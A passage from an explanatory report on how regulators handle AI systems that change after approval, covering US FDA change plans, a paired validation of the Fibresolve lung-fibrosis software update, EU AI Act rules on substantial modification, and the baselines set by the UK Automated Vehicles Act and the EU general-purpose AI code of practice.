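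A 2026 research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Dabek and colleagues gives a much lower figure. They found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024, only 15 are left for 2023 and 2025 together, even though the final guidance came out just before 2025 began. The two teams probably counted plans or devices differently, but both found that most makers go without a plan.

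Dabek and colleagues also found that 90% of the plans contained a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 72% an impact assessment, and 74% arrangements for notifying users. Some of the missing parts may exist but not appear in public documents. Among the plans with notification arrangements, 70% used labeling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not know that the software had changed.

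Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are still unsure how to manage a changing model under the new policy, and that the numbers are low partly because the policy is new. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. They conclude that there are "unidentified barriers."

One barrier may be that a plan takes a lot of work and is worthwhile only if the company updates often. A company needs a new submission to add a plan to a device already on sale, and generally another to change the plan. The median review took 151 days on the route most devices use. A company that expects one large update in three years may find it easier to submit that update when it is ready.

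### One update from plan to result

Fibresolve is software from the American company IMVARIA that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It analyzes chest scans and can be used before doctors decide on an invasive test such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the second version performed. The team behind the paper includes IMVARIA researchers.

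The first version used only the scan. The second adds another image model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can blow out after a deep breath). The software combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the software falls back to the first version.

Under the plan, the new version had to meet two sets of criteria:

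- Its sensitivity had to be significantly above 30% and its specificity significantly above 80%, the same thresholds that the original had to meet.
- Neither measure could be more than ten percentage points below the first version's, tested at a one-sided significance level of 5%.

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original trial.

| Measure | First version | Second version | Difference in points (95% interval) |
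|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed. It found three more cases of IPF and gave three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that the second was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. This is good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse on these patients, but weak evidence that the update improved it.

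A ten-point margin is generous for a test that finds only 41% of cases, since an update that lost ten points would miss about a quarter of the patients whom the first version catches. The fixed threshold is much stricter. To show a sensitivity above 30% at the 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 cases, and the first version found 34. If later updates have to meet this threshold on the same patients, they can miss only one more case than the first version did, whatever the margin allows.

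Using the same patients for both versions also made a small trial much more informative. With two separate groups of this size, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity would have extended about 15 percentage points either way. But each time developers see results from the same 300 patients, they learn something about which changes improve results on them, and later versions may fit those patients too closely. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

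The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so neither version's score shows how well it works on today's patients and scanners. In patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the update was no worse for these patients but still missed most cases.

### The European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has its own exception for planned changes. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified the change and its effect on performance at the first assessment and recorded both in the technical documentation.

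Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act only requires the provider to stay within the changes it described, not to compare the system with an earlier version. Article 15 comes closer to a "never worse" rule because it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. But it doesn't specify what to compare a system with or how much worse it may perform.

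Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. This rule could cover the sepsis system that learns from records its own warnings have changed. One remedy would be to hide some borderline warnings from doctors, but the provider chooses the method.

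Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed a provider's plan has to be. Until official standards settle the question, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This approach is cautious, but if regulators also applied it to planned changes, little would remain of the exception for such changes.

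Khan and Saeed give the example of an AI assistant that decides how urgently patients need care and runs on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains its model, the assistant may start to rank patients differently even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything. Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment and, in the meantime, a return to the last validated version. The hospital can return to that version only if the supplier still offers the old model, so it would need to secure access in its contract.

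Medical AI also has to comply with European device law, which has no equivalent to the AI Act's concept of substantial modification. An update that the AI Act exempts could therefore still need review under device law. Providers can combine the two assessments in one procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

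The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to certain systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, although the Commission had wanted the delay to depend on when standards were ready. As of December 2026, a maker of medical AI in Europe does not yet have to follow either article.

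Medical AI may never have to follow these AI Act rules directly. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for medical AI. The proposal would move medical devices into a group of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to other laws. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the articles that apply to this group, and they don't include Article 15 or Article 43. The rule on feedback loops would then bind medical AI only if lawmakers added it to the device rules.

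### Baselines for cars and general-purpose models

Two rules outside medicine use different baselines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on human drivers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The table compares them with the two medical rules.

| Rule | Comparison | Who checks | Can small losses add up? |
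|---|---|---|---|
| US change plan | New version against the original and the last version | The maker, under a plan that the FDA has reviewed | Yes, if the system had improved, but not far below the original |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | New version against the changes the provider planned | The provider, after an initial conformity assessment | Yes, within the planned range |
| UK driving standard | Automated vehicles against careful and competent human drivers | The government, with the company responsible for each vehicle | Yes, down to the human standard |
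| EU code of practice | A new model's risks against those of a reference model | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the reference model keeps changing |

The British act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim matters because automated vehicles that crash as often per mile as humans could still increase the total number of crashes if they add traffic.

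"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than matching the average driver. It resembles the standard that British courts use to judge careless driving. A court can apply it to one incident, but nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. To compare crash rates, regulators would have to estimate how often such drivers crash. They might leave out crashes that involve alcohol, speeding or phone use, but the baseline would depend on which crashes they excluded.

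The Secretary of State for Transport authorizes vehicles and must monitor how they perform on the road. A company is responsible for making sure each vehicle still meets the legal test for self-driving. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

A series of worsening updates cannot lower the human standard, but that standard gives little protection to people who already benefit from a much safer car. Suppose a company's cars have one-fifth the injury crash rate of careful human drivers. Sixteen updates in a row could each raise that rate by 10%, and the cars would still be slightly safer than the humans. To prevent that decline, regulators would also need to compare each update with the company's own best version.

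The EU code covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with making biological weapons. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories normally need independent outside experts to evaluate a new model, but they can skip this for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

A new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm. Its scores on the relevant benchmarks, which measure dangerous abilities, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else known about it should suggest a greater risk. A new model could still qualify if it were much less useful than the reference model.

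The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code appeared, or one that has gone through the code's full risk assessment. A newer model can therefore become the next reference. The code also permits minor increases in ability if they do not materially raise the risk. If each model scored two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the company judged each increase minor, the tenth successor would score 20 points higher than the first model.

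The code limits this drift in two ways. The company must still judge each model's total risk to be acceptable, and if a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or apply the full requirements. But the company judges the risk itself, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators most likely to question its judgment.
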